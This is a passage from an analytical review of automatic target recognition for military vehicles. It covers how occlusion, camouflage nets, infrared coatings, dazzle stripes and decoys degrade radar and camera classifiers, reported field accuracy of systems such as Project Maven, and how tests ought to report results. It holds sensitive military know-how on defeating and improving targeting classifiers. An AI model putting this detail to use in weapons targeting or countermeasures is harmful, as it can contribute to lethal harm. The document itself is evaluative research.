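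Small objects were the main difficulty. RT-DETR's strict mAP was 54.9 on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 7.7 on those smaller than 32 by 32. These figures cover people as well as vehicles. Some errors on tanks would hardly matter to an operator, because the predicted box left out only the gun barrel.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train any detector on STORE, so they did not measure how much military images would help. Small objects might remain difficult even with such training. The drone and ground images also come from different countries, so comparing them does not separate the effect of viewpoint from that of snow.

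Liezenga and colleagues tested whether training on civilian images helps a detector find military vehicles, but did not test whether it helps identify the type of vehicle. They merged all vehicles into one class because VisDrone has no military types, so a T-72 labelled "vehicle" counted as correct. A classifier needs real or simulated images of both the T-72 and the T-62 to tell them apart.

Civilian vehicles could still be useful for estimating how much accuracy classifiers lose when conditions change, which is how ATRNet-STAR uses them. But in the infrared range test, the same detector scored nearly four times as high on the T-72 as on the pickup after the same change in distance. A benchmark of only pickups would have greatly overstated the loss for tanks, and one with other civilian vehicles might understate it.

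## What do partial hiding and camouflage do to recognition?

Almost every vehicle in the tests described so far stood in plain view. In war, crews park behind walls or under trees, hang nets over their vehicles, repaint them and set out decoys. These measures affect radar and camera images differently.

| Measure | Effect on a radar image | Effect on a visible or infrared image |
|---|---|---|
| A wall, bank or tree stands in front of the vehicle | Part of the vehicle goes dark, and nearby tall objects can overlap it through layover | Part of the outline disappears, and the rest stays the same |
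| A net or foliage covers the vehicle | The vehicle's echoes weaken, and the cover adds echoes of its own | The outline breaks up, and the cover masks some of the heat |
| Paint or a coating alters the surface | Ordinary paint, much thinner than the wavelength, changes almost nothing, while an absorbing coating weakens the echoes | Colour, contrast or apparent temperature changes, but the shape does not |
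| A decoy imitates the vehicle | The decoy must return similar echoes from similar positions | The decoy must copy the shape and, for infrared, the heat |

A camouflage net weakens a radar echo twice, because the pulse passes through it on the way in and on the way out. If the net lets a quarter of the power through each time, only a sixteenth of the echo's power remains. The weaker scattering centres may then be no brighter than the surrounding ground, while the strongest remain visible.

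In infrared, a coating can change how warm a vehicle looks without changing its temperature, because the camera receives both heat the surface emits and heat it reflects from its surroundings. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that metals typically emit only 5% to 30% as much as an ideal emitter. A metal panel at 60 °C that emits 20% and reflects ground at 20 °C therefore looks like an ordinary surface at about 30 °C.

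### Removing scattering centres

In 2001, two researchers at the University of California at Riverside published a radar experiment on hidden vehicles. Their recogniser reduces an image to its strongest scattering centres, often 40. For each pair of centres, it searches a table built from library images for vehicles with two centres the same distance apart in range and cross-range. For measured images, the brightnesses must also agree to within 9%. Each match counts as one vote for a vehicle at a particular azimuth.

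If n scatterers remain visible, the correct vehicle gets about n(n − 1)/2 votes. This gives 780 votes when all 40 are visible, 190 when 20 are, and 66 when 12 are. Chance matches give wrong vehicles votes too, but these seldom agree on one azimuth and position, so the correct vehicle can win with a small share of the votes it would get if all its scatterers were visible.

No radar images of hidden vehicles were publicly available at the time, so the researchers simulated the hiding. They deleted scatterers in order from one side of the vehicle, as if it had backed into a line of trees. They then added the same number of scatterers at random positions with random brightness, to imitate echoes from whatever was hiding it.

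On simulated images of three tanks and a missile launcher, the recogniser was right 98.6% of the time with 60% of the scatterers removed. With 80% to 90% removed, it did little better than chance (25%). On measured MSTAR images of four vehicles, a version that also used brightness got 3,410 of 3,420 right with 70% removed. At the highest levels of removal, its accuracy fell to about 50%. It still recognised the ZSU-23-4 more than 90% of the time but did little better than chance at telling the other three apart.

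The recogniser would probably perform much worse in the field than in these tests. On the MSTAR images, the vote counts were just above n(n − 1)/2, so nearly every remaining scatterer matched its library entry. The recogniser also found the exact azimuth in 98.7% of the images with 70% of the scatterers removed. Both results suggest that the test images were library images with some scatterers replaced. In a new image, many scatterers would differ from the library even if nothing were hidden, because the researchers note that a significant number disappear within a few degrees of rotation. They did test random position errors, and the recogniser tolerated errors of about one pixel with up to 70% of the scatterers removed.

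To measure false alarms, the researchers added images of a BRDM-2, a vehicle not in the library, and set the recogniser to label an image "unknown" if the best match had too few votes. With 70% of the scatterers removed from every vehicle and a minimum of 65 votes, it still identified 99.7% of the known vehicles. It mistook 6 of the 243 BRDM-2 images (2.5%) for known vehicles.

Avoiding false alarms can reduce correct identifications. In the simulated images with 60% removed, the researchers required the winner to have at least 10% more votes than the runner-up. This kept the false alarm rate for an unknown tank at 3.1% but lowered correct identification from 98.6% to 82.9%. The classifier labeled nearly all the targets it no longer identified correctly as "unknown" instead of giving them a wrong name.

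A BRDM-2 in plain view is harder to reject than a hidden one because more of its scatterers can match by chance. The researchers estimated that rejecting it would require a threshold of about 200 votes. A known vehicle gets that many only if about half of its scatterers are visible, so the recogniser could not identify any vehicle that was more than half hidden. This limit is more realistic than 70%, since an enemy who hides tanks will not hide all the other vehicles in the area.

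The researchers also simulated a T-80 tank with another tank parked 2.1 m away, including the echoes that bounced between them. The recogniser identified the T-80 in 352 of 360 views (98%), and most failures came when the other tank stood broadside in front of it. Changes to the vehicle itself reduced accuracy far more. Turned turrets and a raised missile lowered it to 70% with only 30% of the scatterers removed, though that test used 20 scatterers instead of 40.

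### Blanking out part of the image

Researchers usually test deep networks for partial hiding by setting some pixels to zero. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which introduced HDANet, did this on the standard ten-class MSTAR test, zeroing a square at a random position in the central 64 by 64 pixels of each image. The largest square measured 15 by 15 pixels, or 4.5 m on a side.

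| Network | Full image | Largest square blanked |
|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| ECCNet | 98.7% | 84.0% |
| MVGGNet | 98.3% | 79.9% |
| A-ConvNet | 98.1% | 74.8% |
| A-ConvNet with clutter removed | 94.9% | 80.5% |

HDANet and ECCNet scored highest with the largest square blanked out. Both use capsules, which are groups of outputs that preserve the relative positions of features as well as their strength. This could help a network recognise a vehicle from the parts that remain.

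One square at a random position would touch a vehicle 7 m long and 3.3 m wide in just under half of the images. A-ConvNet lost 23 points, so it either failed on about half of the images where the square touched the vehicle or also lost accuracy when the square covered only ground. The last row of the table supports the second explanation, because A-ConvNet lost only 14 points when the clutter had already been removed and a blank square on the ground could not change the image.

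The Riverside recogniser scored higher than the networks, but its test was easier, so the scores don't show that it handles hidden vehicles better. It chose among four classes rather than ten, and it was apparently tested on edited copies of its own library. The networks were tested on images taken at a different depression angle from their training images.

### Why a blank square is a poor model of an obstacle

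Liu and colleagues point out that real occlusion in ATRNet-STAR looks different from a patch of zeros. At the factory, the radar shadows of buildings and roadside trees can weaken a vehicle's echoes. In woodland, nearby trees overlap the vehicle through layover and add strong echoes of their own. The Riverside method is more realistic than a patch of zeros in that it puts false scatterers among the real ones.

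How much an obstacle hides also depends on the depression angle. A wall 2 m high that stands 1 m in front of a vehicle blocks the radar's view of the lowest 1.7 m of the near side at 15°, but only 0.3 m at 60°. Layover, however, increases at steeper angles. The top of an 8 m tree appears 2 m closer to the radar at 15° and 14 m closer at 60°, so at 60° echoes from a tree well behind the vehicle can cover it.

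An obstacle can also blur the parts of a vehicle that it only partly hides. If a tree trunk blocks half of the 3° sweep needed for 0.3 m cross-range resolution, the resolution of the part behind it worsens to 0.6 m. Waves reflecting between a wall and the vehicle can add further echoes. Real shadows contain receiver noise, whereas a blank square has sharp edges and a constant value of zero, which a network may learn to recognise.

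ATRNet-STAR could support a better test, but its benchmark does not sort images by how much of the vehicle is hidden. Some networks had near-chance accuracy in woodland, but this result cannot isolate the effect of hiding because the ground there was also new to them.

Radar tests with real camouflage nets are rare. Secker, English and colleagues (2002), in *CAMEVA*, document a Canadian trial that covered real vehicles with a camouflage screen. The planned experiments included measuring the screen's effect on the strength of the vehicles' radar echoes and on the performance of ATR software. Published accuracy figures for the same vehicles with and without a net are hard to find, though they would be more useful than any simulation of hiding.

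### Nets and foliage in photographs

Camera studies have more evidence from real camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a Grounding DINO detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 190 photographs of seven of these types without camouflage and 303 with it. The camouflage consisted of foliage, nets or multispectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface in several wavebands but leave most of its shape visible.

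The detector's strict mAP fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it, a loss of about a third. Most photographs are close-ups in which the vehicle is still easy to see, so the main difficulty was identifying its type. Six of the seven types have a similar layout of hull, tracks, turret and barrel, and camouflage hides the details that distinguish them.

Stein and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding altered copies of the training photographs. In one version they drew black bars across the image, and in another they used the image generator Qwen to add camouflage to the vehicles. They also fine-tuned Qwen on 14 to 37 real examples of each kind of camouflage. Altered images made up a quarter of the training set in each case.

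| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multispectral covers | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| With generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| With camouflage from the fine-tuned generator | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |

Training with black bars raised the score on foliage by 4.5 points, while generated foliage raised it by 20. Blanking out parts of the image is therefore a poor model of foliage for cameras as well as for radar. Overall, training with generated camouflage recovered 13 of the 30 points lost, although the detector never trained on a real photograph of a camouflaged vehicle.

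Training on unrealistic camouflage images can lower a detector's score. Qwen did not reproduce multispectral covers well, and adding its images to the training set lowered the score on real multispectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9. After fine-tuning, with generated images making up half of the training set, the score rose to 79.8, but that detector scored only 64.9 on all camouflage. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

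The 30-point loss was measured between two sets of photographs that show different vehicles in different places, so some of it may come from light or background. The loss on well-hidden vehicles could be larger, because people seldom publish photographs in which the vehicle is almost impossible to see. The comparison is weakest for multispectral covers, which appear on only four of the seven types.

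Nets and foliage may reduce accuracy so much partly because they cover a vehicle with many small pieces. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues drew grey shapes over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. They tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can name vehicles without training on labelled examples. One version was 81.0% accurate on the original photographs. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when six vertical bars covered about 80% of the image, but by 60 points when thin streaks resembling rain covered the same proportion.

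The black bars leave whole strips of the vehicle intact, while the grey streaks interrupt every part of it. A net should act more like the streaks, although the streaks and bars only imitate real nets and foliage. The percentages also refer to the whole image, so the share of the vehicle hidden can vary between photographs.

van Woerden and colleagues summarise robustness by averaging accuracy over all levels of cover and dividing by the accuracy on uncovered images. When they trained a classifier on top of another version of CLIP, this ratio fell from 54% to 36% for simulated snow, which they describe as a loss of robustness. But accuracy on uncovered images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. Average accuracy under snow therefore went from 30% to 32%, so an operator would still be slightly better off with the trained classifier.

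Combining several kinds of camera makes camouflage less effective, because a cover that works in one waveband may fail in another. Wang and colleagues used a drone to photograph five types of camouflaged vehicle, with each vehicle filling at most about 0.03% of the image. Single-camera detectors had a lenient mAP of 77.2 with polarized visible light, 75.7 with several red and near-infrared bands, and 73.1 with thermal infrared. Combining their detections raised the mAP to 82.7 and the share of vehicles found to 70%.

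Wang and colleagues did not test the vehicles without camouflage, so these scores do not measure how much camouflage reduced accuracy. The combined system missed three in ten vehicles even though the detectors had trained on the same kinds of camouflaged vehicle, an advantage they would not have against a new type of camouflage.

### Striped trucks

Some armies already use camouflage aimed at classifiers. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes Russian military vehicles with vivid stripes, similar to the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War, intended to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint makes vehicles look different from the classifier's training images.

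The reports are evidence that crews use the tactic but not that it works, because they give no detection rates for striped or plain trucks. In *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, an article in the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list*, Novak (2026) notes that many people doubt the tactic's value because human operators, who can easily recognise a striped truck, still take part in key decisions.

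Humphreys also expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. Developers can train on drone footage of striped trucks, after which the stripes may even make a truck easier to identify as military. They may not need much footage, since Stein and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost to foliage and nets by training on generated images. Stripes should be easier to generate than nets, and they leave the vehicle's shape visible, but nobody has published a test of retraining on them. Crews can also change the pattern, so the benefit depends on whether they repaint faster than developers retrain.

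*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that most patterns optimised to confuse a detector were themselves easier to detect than the vehicles they covered.

### Decoys

A decoy is a confuser built to resemble a known target. Standard test sets contain no confusers, so they cannot measure a decoy's effect.

The strength of a radar echo is fairly easy to copy. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones made of foam or wood that carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source. The lens makes their echo similar enough to an armed drone's that air defences treat them as a threat. Imitating a tank would be harder if the classifier used images with 0.3 m detail, because the decoy would also have to match the positions of many scattering centres.

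Maurin, whose company develops decoys, proposes using them against automated classifiers but says their effect on such systems has not been observed. A decoy might work at first, but Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise it later. As with stripes, the advantage would then last only until developers retrain the classifier.

Wang and colleagues suggest that polarized light can help distinguish metal vehicles from non-metallic decoys. Their dataset has separate classes for metal and plastic tanks, and for metal and plastic missile vehicles, so their detectors had to tell the two materials apart. But the overall score of 82.7 also counts missed vehicles and other errors, so it does not show how often the detectors labeled plastic targets as metal.

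The Riverside experiment suggests that decoys would make hidden vehicles harder to recognize. Rejecting an ordinary BRDM-2 in plain view required a minimum of about 200 votes, which already ruled out identifying vehicles more than half hidden. A decoy tank would match more of a real tank's scatterers than a BRDM-2 does, so the minimum would have to be higher. If the decoy got as many votes as a real tank in the open, no minimum could reject it without also rejecting the real one.

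## What do these measurements show about performance in the field?

Accuracy in the field depends on how often each operating condition occurs, which no benchmark measures. Armed forces have published few accuracy figures. Most of the publicly available ones come from an officer's remark or a journalist's reporting, usually without the number of images, the list of classes or a definition of success. These figures suggest that large losses also happen outside the laboratory, but they are too vague to confirm the size of the losses on benchmarks.

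### Public figures from military systems

The best-known figure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One reported it in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program had performed well under perfect conditions, when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The program then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy in this test at "maybe about 25 percent".

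The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence, not a measured accuracy. Simpson gave no accuracy for the original conditions, so the size of the loss is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change lowered accuracy most. The 25% is also hard to judge without knowing the number of classes. It would be worse than guessing if the program only had to choose between "missile" and "no missile", but far above chance if there were many classes.

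In a 2026 article for Air Force Times, Livingstone places the result in "real conditions", but Defense One described a test of an experimental program. The account is still valuable because it covers confidence, which Shaya's angle experiments did not measure. If the program was about 90% confident in most of its wrong answers, a confidence threshold would have caught few of them.

The other widely quoted figures concern Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, describes the 84% and 60% as test results and notes that deserts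 dominated the training data. Air Force Times applies the same figures to objects in general, and says Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

It is unclear what the 60% measures. If an area contains 100 tanks, and the software finds 60 of them but also labels 200 other objects as tanks, it has found 60% of the tanks, but only 23% of its "tank" labels are right. The snow figure should also be compared with a human score on the same images, because soldiers also find snow-covered tanks harder to recognise.

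Several more figures come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026) report these figures in their reviews of the book. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a separate estimate to Air Force Times.

| Setting | Reported figure | What it seems to count | What is unknown |
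|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use of Maven | More than half of detections wrong (Kraus) | Objects marked in drone video | Share of real objects missed |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% success (*Point, click, destroy*) | Probably detection of people | Definition of success |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre (*Point, click, destroy*) | False alarms of all kinds | Correct detections in the same area |
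| Ukrainian drones, 2026 | Less than half of targets captured (Air Force Times) | Targets that automatic targeting can capture | Number of attempts |

The drop in the Philippines is the field result most like a scene-change test. People there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and the models lost 57% of their original success rate. Shaya's radar classifier lost 76% in new scenes, but on a harder task. Matviyuk's figure is a manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, although a manufacturer has little commercial reason to understate its product's performance.

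There is no public recognition rate for software running on board drones. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes American attempts to run recognition there as unsuccessful so far, partly because the software was hard to fit to many different drones. In demonstrations, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. No vehicle benchmark includes this condition.

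Exercises have produced demonstrations rather than success rates. During a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). One correct detection shows that the parts of the system can work together, but it doesn't show how often they do.

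Better evaluations than these exist, but figures from official test offices are hard to find in public. Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues (2008) compared radar classifiers using the same ground targets and evaluation methods in *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar Final Report of NATO RTO SET-053/RTG-29*. Specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations took part, but the report is marked NATO RESTRICTED.

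Air Force Times and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* trace the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to faulty target records rather than to software that misidentified an object in an image, so the strike does not measure classifier accuracy.

### How the mix of conditions changes overall accuracy

If a classifier has accuracy aᵢ under condition i, and a share wᵢ of its images comes from that condition, its overall accuracy is

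$$A=\sum_i w_i a_i$$

One example is Shaya's network trained at a depression angle of 15°. The table below combines its accuracy at each angle with three invented mixes of angles.

| Depression angle | Accuracy | Mostly shallow | Even mix | Mostly steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 30° | 54.6% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| 45° | 41.0% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 60° | 22.4% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
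| **Overall accuracy** | | **67.7%** | **51.5%** | **36.1%** |

The first overall figure is 0.50 × 88.0 + 0.30 × 54.6 + 0.15 × 41.0 + 0.05 × 22.4, or about 67.7%. The same network could therefore be right about two thirds of the time in one campaign and about one third of the time in another.

Even 67.7% is probably too high, because the 88.0% accuracy at 15° is a validation score inflated by near-duplicates of the training images. If the true accuracy at 15° were 80%, overall accuracy would fall to 63.7% in the first mix and, by a smaller amount, to 35.7% in the last.

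The enemy partly determines the mix of depression angles. Over flat ground, an aircraft flying at 10 km sees a target 37 km away at a depression angle of 15° and one 6 km away at 60°, so air defences that keep the aircraft at a distance also keep its angles shallow. This would raise the accuracy of the network in the table but lower that of a network trained at 60°.

The same calculation applies to vehicle types. The network that Camus and colleagues trained on images from two simulators recognised 99% of D7 bulldozers but 76% of T-72s. Its overall score of 88% would be a poor forecast of its accuracy on a battlefield where most of the vehicles are T-72s.

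### When several conditions change together

The weighted sum still works when angle, ground and equipment all change, but only if someone has measured accuracy for each combination. Most studies change one condition at a time, and the losses they report cannot simply be combined.

In Shaya's experiments, changing the angle from 15° to 30° lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 54.6%, and moving to a new scene lowered it from 96.8% to 22.8%. The two losses can't be added to estimate the effect of both changes together, because they total 107 percentage points, more than the starting accuracy. Multiplying the 88.0% starting accuracy by the fractions retained after each change, 62% and 24%, predicts an accuracy of about 13%.

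Multiplication is only right if the two changes act independently. If the new angle mainly affects images that the network already misclassifies in the new scene, accuracy could stay near 23%. If each change removes a cue that the network uses to classify images correctly under the other change, accuracy could fall to chance, 2.5%.

This second possibility is realistic because a network can have two cues for the same answer. On MSTAR, a network can classify most chips from the vehicle alone or from the ground alone. It may therefore classify an altered vehicle on familiar ground correctly, or a familiar vehicle on new ground, but fail when both change.

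The effects of different changes can also partly cancel. A wall hides less of a vehicle at 60° than at 15°, so the steeper view may help even though the network was not trained on it. It may not help if layover from nearby trees covers the vehicle.

ATRNet-STAR contains the images needed to measure the effects of angle and scene, both separately and together. Researchers could train a classifier on the sandstone scene at 15°, then test it on the same vehicles with only the angle changed, only the scene changed, and both changed. None of the dataset's fixed splits makes this comparison. Simpson's test changed everything together, so its results can't be used to separate the causes of the accuracy loss.

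### Why field accuracy may be lower than benchmark scores

Training and test images in the standard benchmarks come from the same sites, so networks can learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle. Military experience is consistent with this. Manson told Bateman that early in the 2022 invasion, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. But the targets and available images changed along with the ground, so this example does not isolate the background's effect as masking experiments do.

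A second reason is that classification benchmarks contain only known vehicles, already cropped from the larger image. In use, most of the scene is neither a target nor anything like one. According to *Point, click, destroy*, early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. A test that uses only cropped images of vehicles cannot reveal such errors.

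Even a modest false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000. If the area contains 50 tanks and the software finds 60% of them, only 30 of its 1,030 detections, or about 3%, are correct. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each detection would need almost three hours to check them all. The 60% and the ten false alarms come from different reports and may describe different versions of the software, but the calculation shows that a recognition rate is a poor guide to performance in the field without a false alarm rate.

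Benchmark vehicles also stand uncovered and undamaged while the sensor passes. In Ukraine, Maven struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, though it is unclear whether such wrecks should count as tanks. Matviyuk blames camouflage for the low capture rate of automatic targeting and considers the technology effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. Stein and colleagues measured a loss of about a third on photographs of camouflaged vehicles, which agrees with this explanation, though the two measures differ.

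These reasons make a strong case against using 99% accuracy on MSTAR to predict accuracy in the field. Every public field rate is much lower, and there is both experimental and field evidence for each of the three problems. The case is weaker against scores from tests that already change the conditions, such as 22% at 60°, because those scores could also underestimate field accuracy.

### Why field accuracy may be higher than changed-condition scores

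An operator knows the sensor's band, polarization and depression angle, and can choose a network trained to match. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, training on images from the test angle raised accuracy at 60° from 22% to 69% for the vehicles that the library covered. Changed-condition tests rule out this choice by design. But matching requires suitable images of the right vehicles, and it does not help with camouflage or the direction a parked vehicle faces, because the operator does not know those in advance.

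Combining detections across video frames can also help. Maven's first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off and distracted the operators, Manson told Hendrix. Suppose the software detects a vehicle in 30% of frames and mistakes a particular bush for a vehicle in 1% of frames. If a single detection in 30 frames raises an alarm, the vehicle almost always triggers it, but the bush also triggers it 26% of the time. If the alarm requires five detections, the vehicle still triggers it 97% of the time and the bush almost never does.

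These figures assume that errors in different frames are independent. But a rock that looks like a building in one frame usually looks like a building in the next, and a camouflaged tank can stay hidden in all of them. Banas and Kreucher similarly found that, with radar, twelve views from all around a vehicle helped much more than twelve neighbouring ones. A drone that circles its target would therefore gain more than one that watches it from one side.

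Other sensors may fail for different reasons. Manson told Bateman that Maven's current platform can take in about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals, so a tank hidden under a net might still be detected by its radio transmissions. The published gains from combining sensors are small. In the test by Wang and colleagues, combining three kinds of camera scored 5.5 points higher on camouflaged vehicles than the best single one. There is no public data on how much signals intelligence adds to image recognition.

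Developers can also retrain on recent images. In February 2022, American staff collected more satellite images of Ukraine and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find targets, as Bateman and Manson recount. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. With Maven's help, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus.

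This is good evidence that retraining made the models useful, but it does not measure accuracy. The number of targets passed on also depends on how many vehicles were present, how much imagery arrived and how many analysts checked it. A column on a road is easier to find than a tank under trees, and a model trained on images of that column may do worse elsewhere.

Retraining takes a lot of labelled data. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and in 2021–22 Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. More footage is now available, and Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of it to train models for drones. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the number of different vehicles, places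 and seasons matters more than the number of hours. The footage also cannot cover future wars in places where nobody has filmed.

Human review is the hardest of these safeguards to evaluate. People who check only what the software marks can remove false alarms but cannot recover targets it missed. In an illustration using Bloomberg's figures, Maven finds 60% of tanks, soldiers recognise 84% of those, and together they identify only about 50%. If soldiers and Maven instead search separately, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 94% of the tanks, but the false alarms from both then need checking.

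There is some evidence that people and software miss different things. *Point, click, destroy* reports that before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, while Maven later detected the man in the same video in less than a second. But human review can also become a formality. Kraus reports that one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in a "rapid staccato". A test of human review would have to record how many wrong detections people accept when they work at operational speed.

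Matching the training images to the operating conditions has by far the best support of these reasons for optimism. Repeated looks at a target help when the views differ enough. Public evidence shows that other sensors and human review can help in particular cases, but not how much they help overall.

### What a test must report to support a field claim

Dudgeon lists three basic measures: the probability of detecting a target, the false alarm rate, and a confusion matrix. Classification benchmarks usually provide only the confusion matrix or its average. The false alarm rate should be given per square kilometre or per hour of video, for example, so that an operator can estimate the workload.

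A test should also separate conditions that the system knows from those it does not. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, made this distinction for the MSTAR programme. They sorted everything that shapes an image into three groups:

- Class factors are what the system tries to determine, such as the target's type and orientation.
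- Known factors are available during recognition, such as the depression and squint angles.
- Noise factors are unknown, and the system does not try to determine them. Examples are dents, small articulations and noise in the sensor.

Ross and colleagues wanted image features that respond strongly to class factors, weakly to noise factors, and predictably to known factors. They called low sensitivity to noise factors "robustness". Their report is about the features a recogniser measures, but the distinction between known and noise factors is also useful for whole systems. A loss of accuracy caused by depression angle may be manageable if it is predictable, because the operator can see the angle and switch networks or call an analyst. The operator has no such warning when the loss is caused by a hidden change of equipment.

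Accuracy and robustness describe the current system, but an operator also needs to know its extensibility, meaning how easily developers can add a new vehicle or condition. Assessing this for the overnight retraining in Ukraine would require reporting how many images the developers added, how long the work took, and how accuracy changed both in snow and on the older desert images. Utility is whether the system helps people do their job. Testers could measure it by giving two groups of analysts the same images but giving only one group the software, then comparing the targets found, the false alarms accepted and the time taken.

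Sample size matters as much as the choice of measure. If Simpson's 25% came from 20 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. With 2,000 trials, it would run from 23% to 27%. Repeated frames of one missile launcher are not independent trials, so testers should report how many different vehicles, places and sensor passes they included. They should also compare the system's confidence with its accuracy. About 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right, and testers should check this separately under changed conditions.

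No test can cover every combination of conditions, so some figures have to come from a performance model, which predicts results from properties such as target variability and background complexity. Dudgeon warns that running a recogniser on large datasets may reveal little about situations missing from them. Mathematical models can fill some of these gaps, but they often assume bell-shaped distributions and independent sources of information to keep the calculation possible. When those assumptions are too crude, simulating many random cases is an alternative. A model's predictions for combined changes would still need checking against measured images for at least a few combinations.

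Dudgeon also recommended a standard series of recognition problems of increasing complexity. Such a series could start with known vehicles in the open, then add new terrain, unfamiliar vehicles and camouflage, first separately and then together. Predicting field performance from the results would also require an estimate of how often each situation occurs, preferably from records of past missions.

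US policy requires more realistic testing than the public benchmarks offer. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires tests to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic operational environments, against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The standard MSTAR test has no opponent, and even tests with camouflage use a fixed set of images in which nobody reacts to the classifier.

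The directive also calls for further testing after a system changes, which is difficult when developers retrain overnight. Testers could keep some recent footage out of training, choosing whole days and places rather than individual frames, and run each new version on it before use. They would also have to keep the older test images, to check that a model retrained for snow can still recognise a tank in summer.
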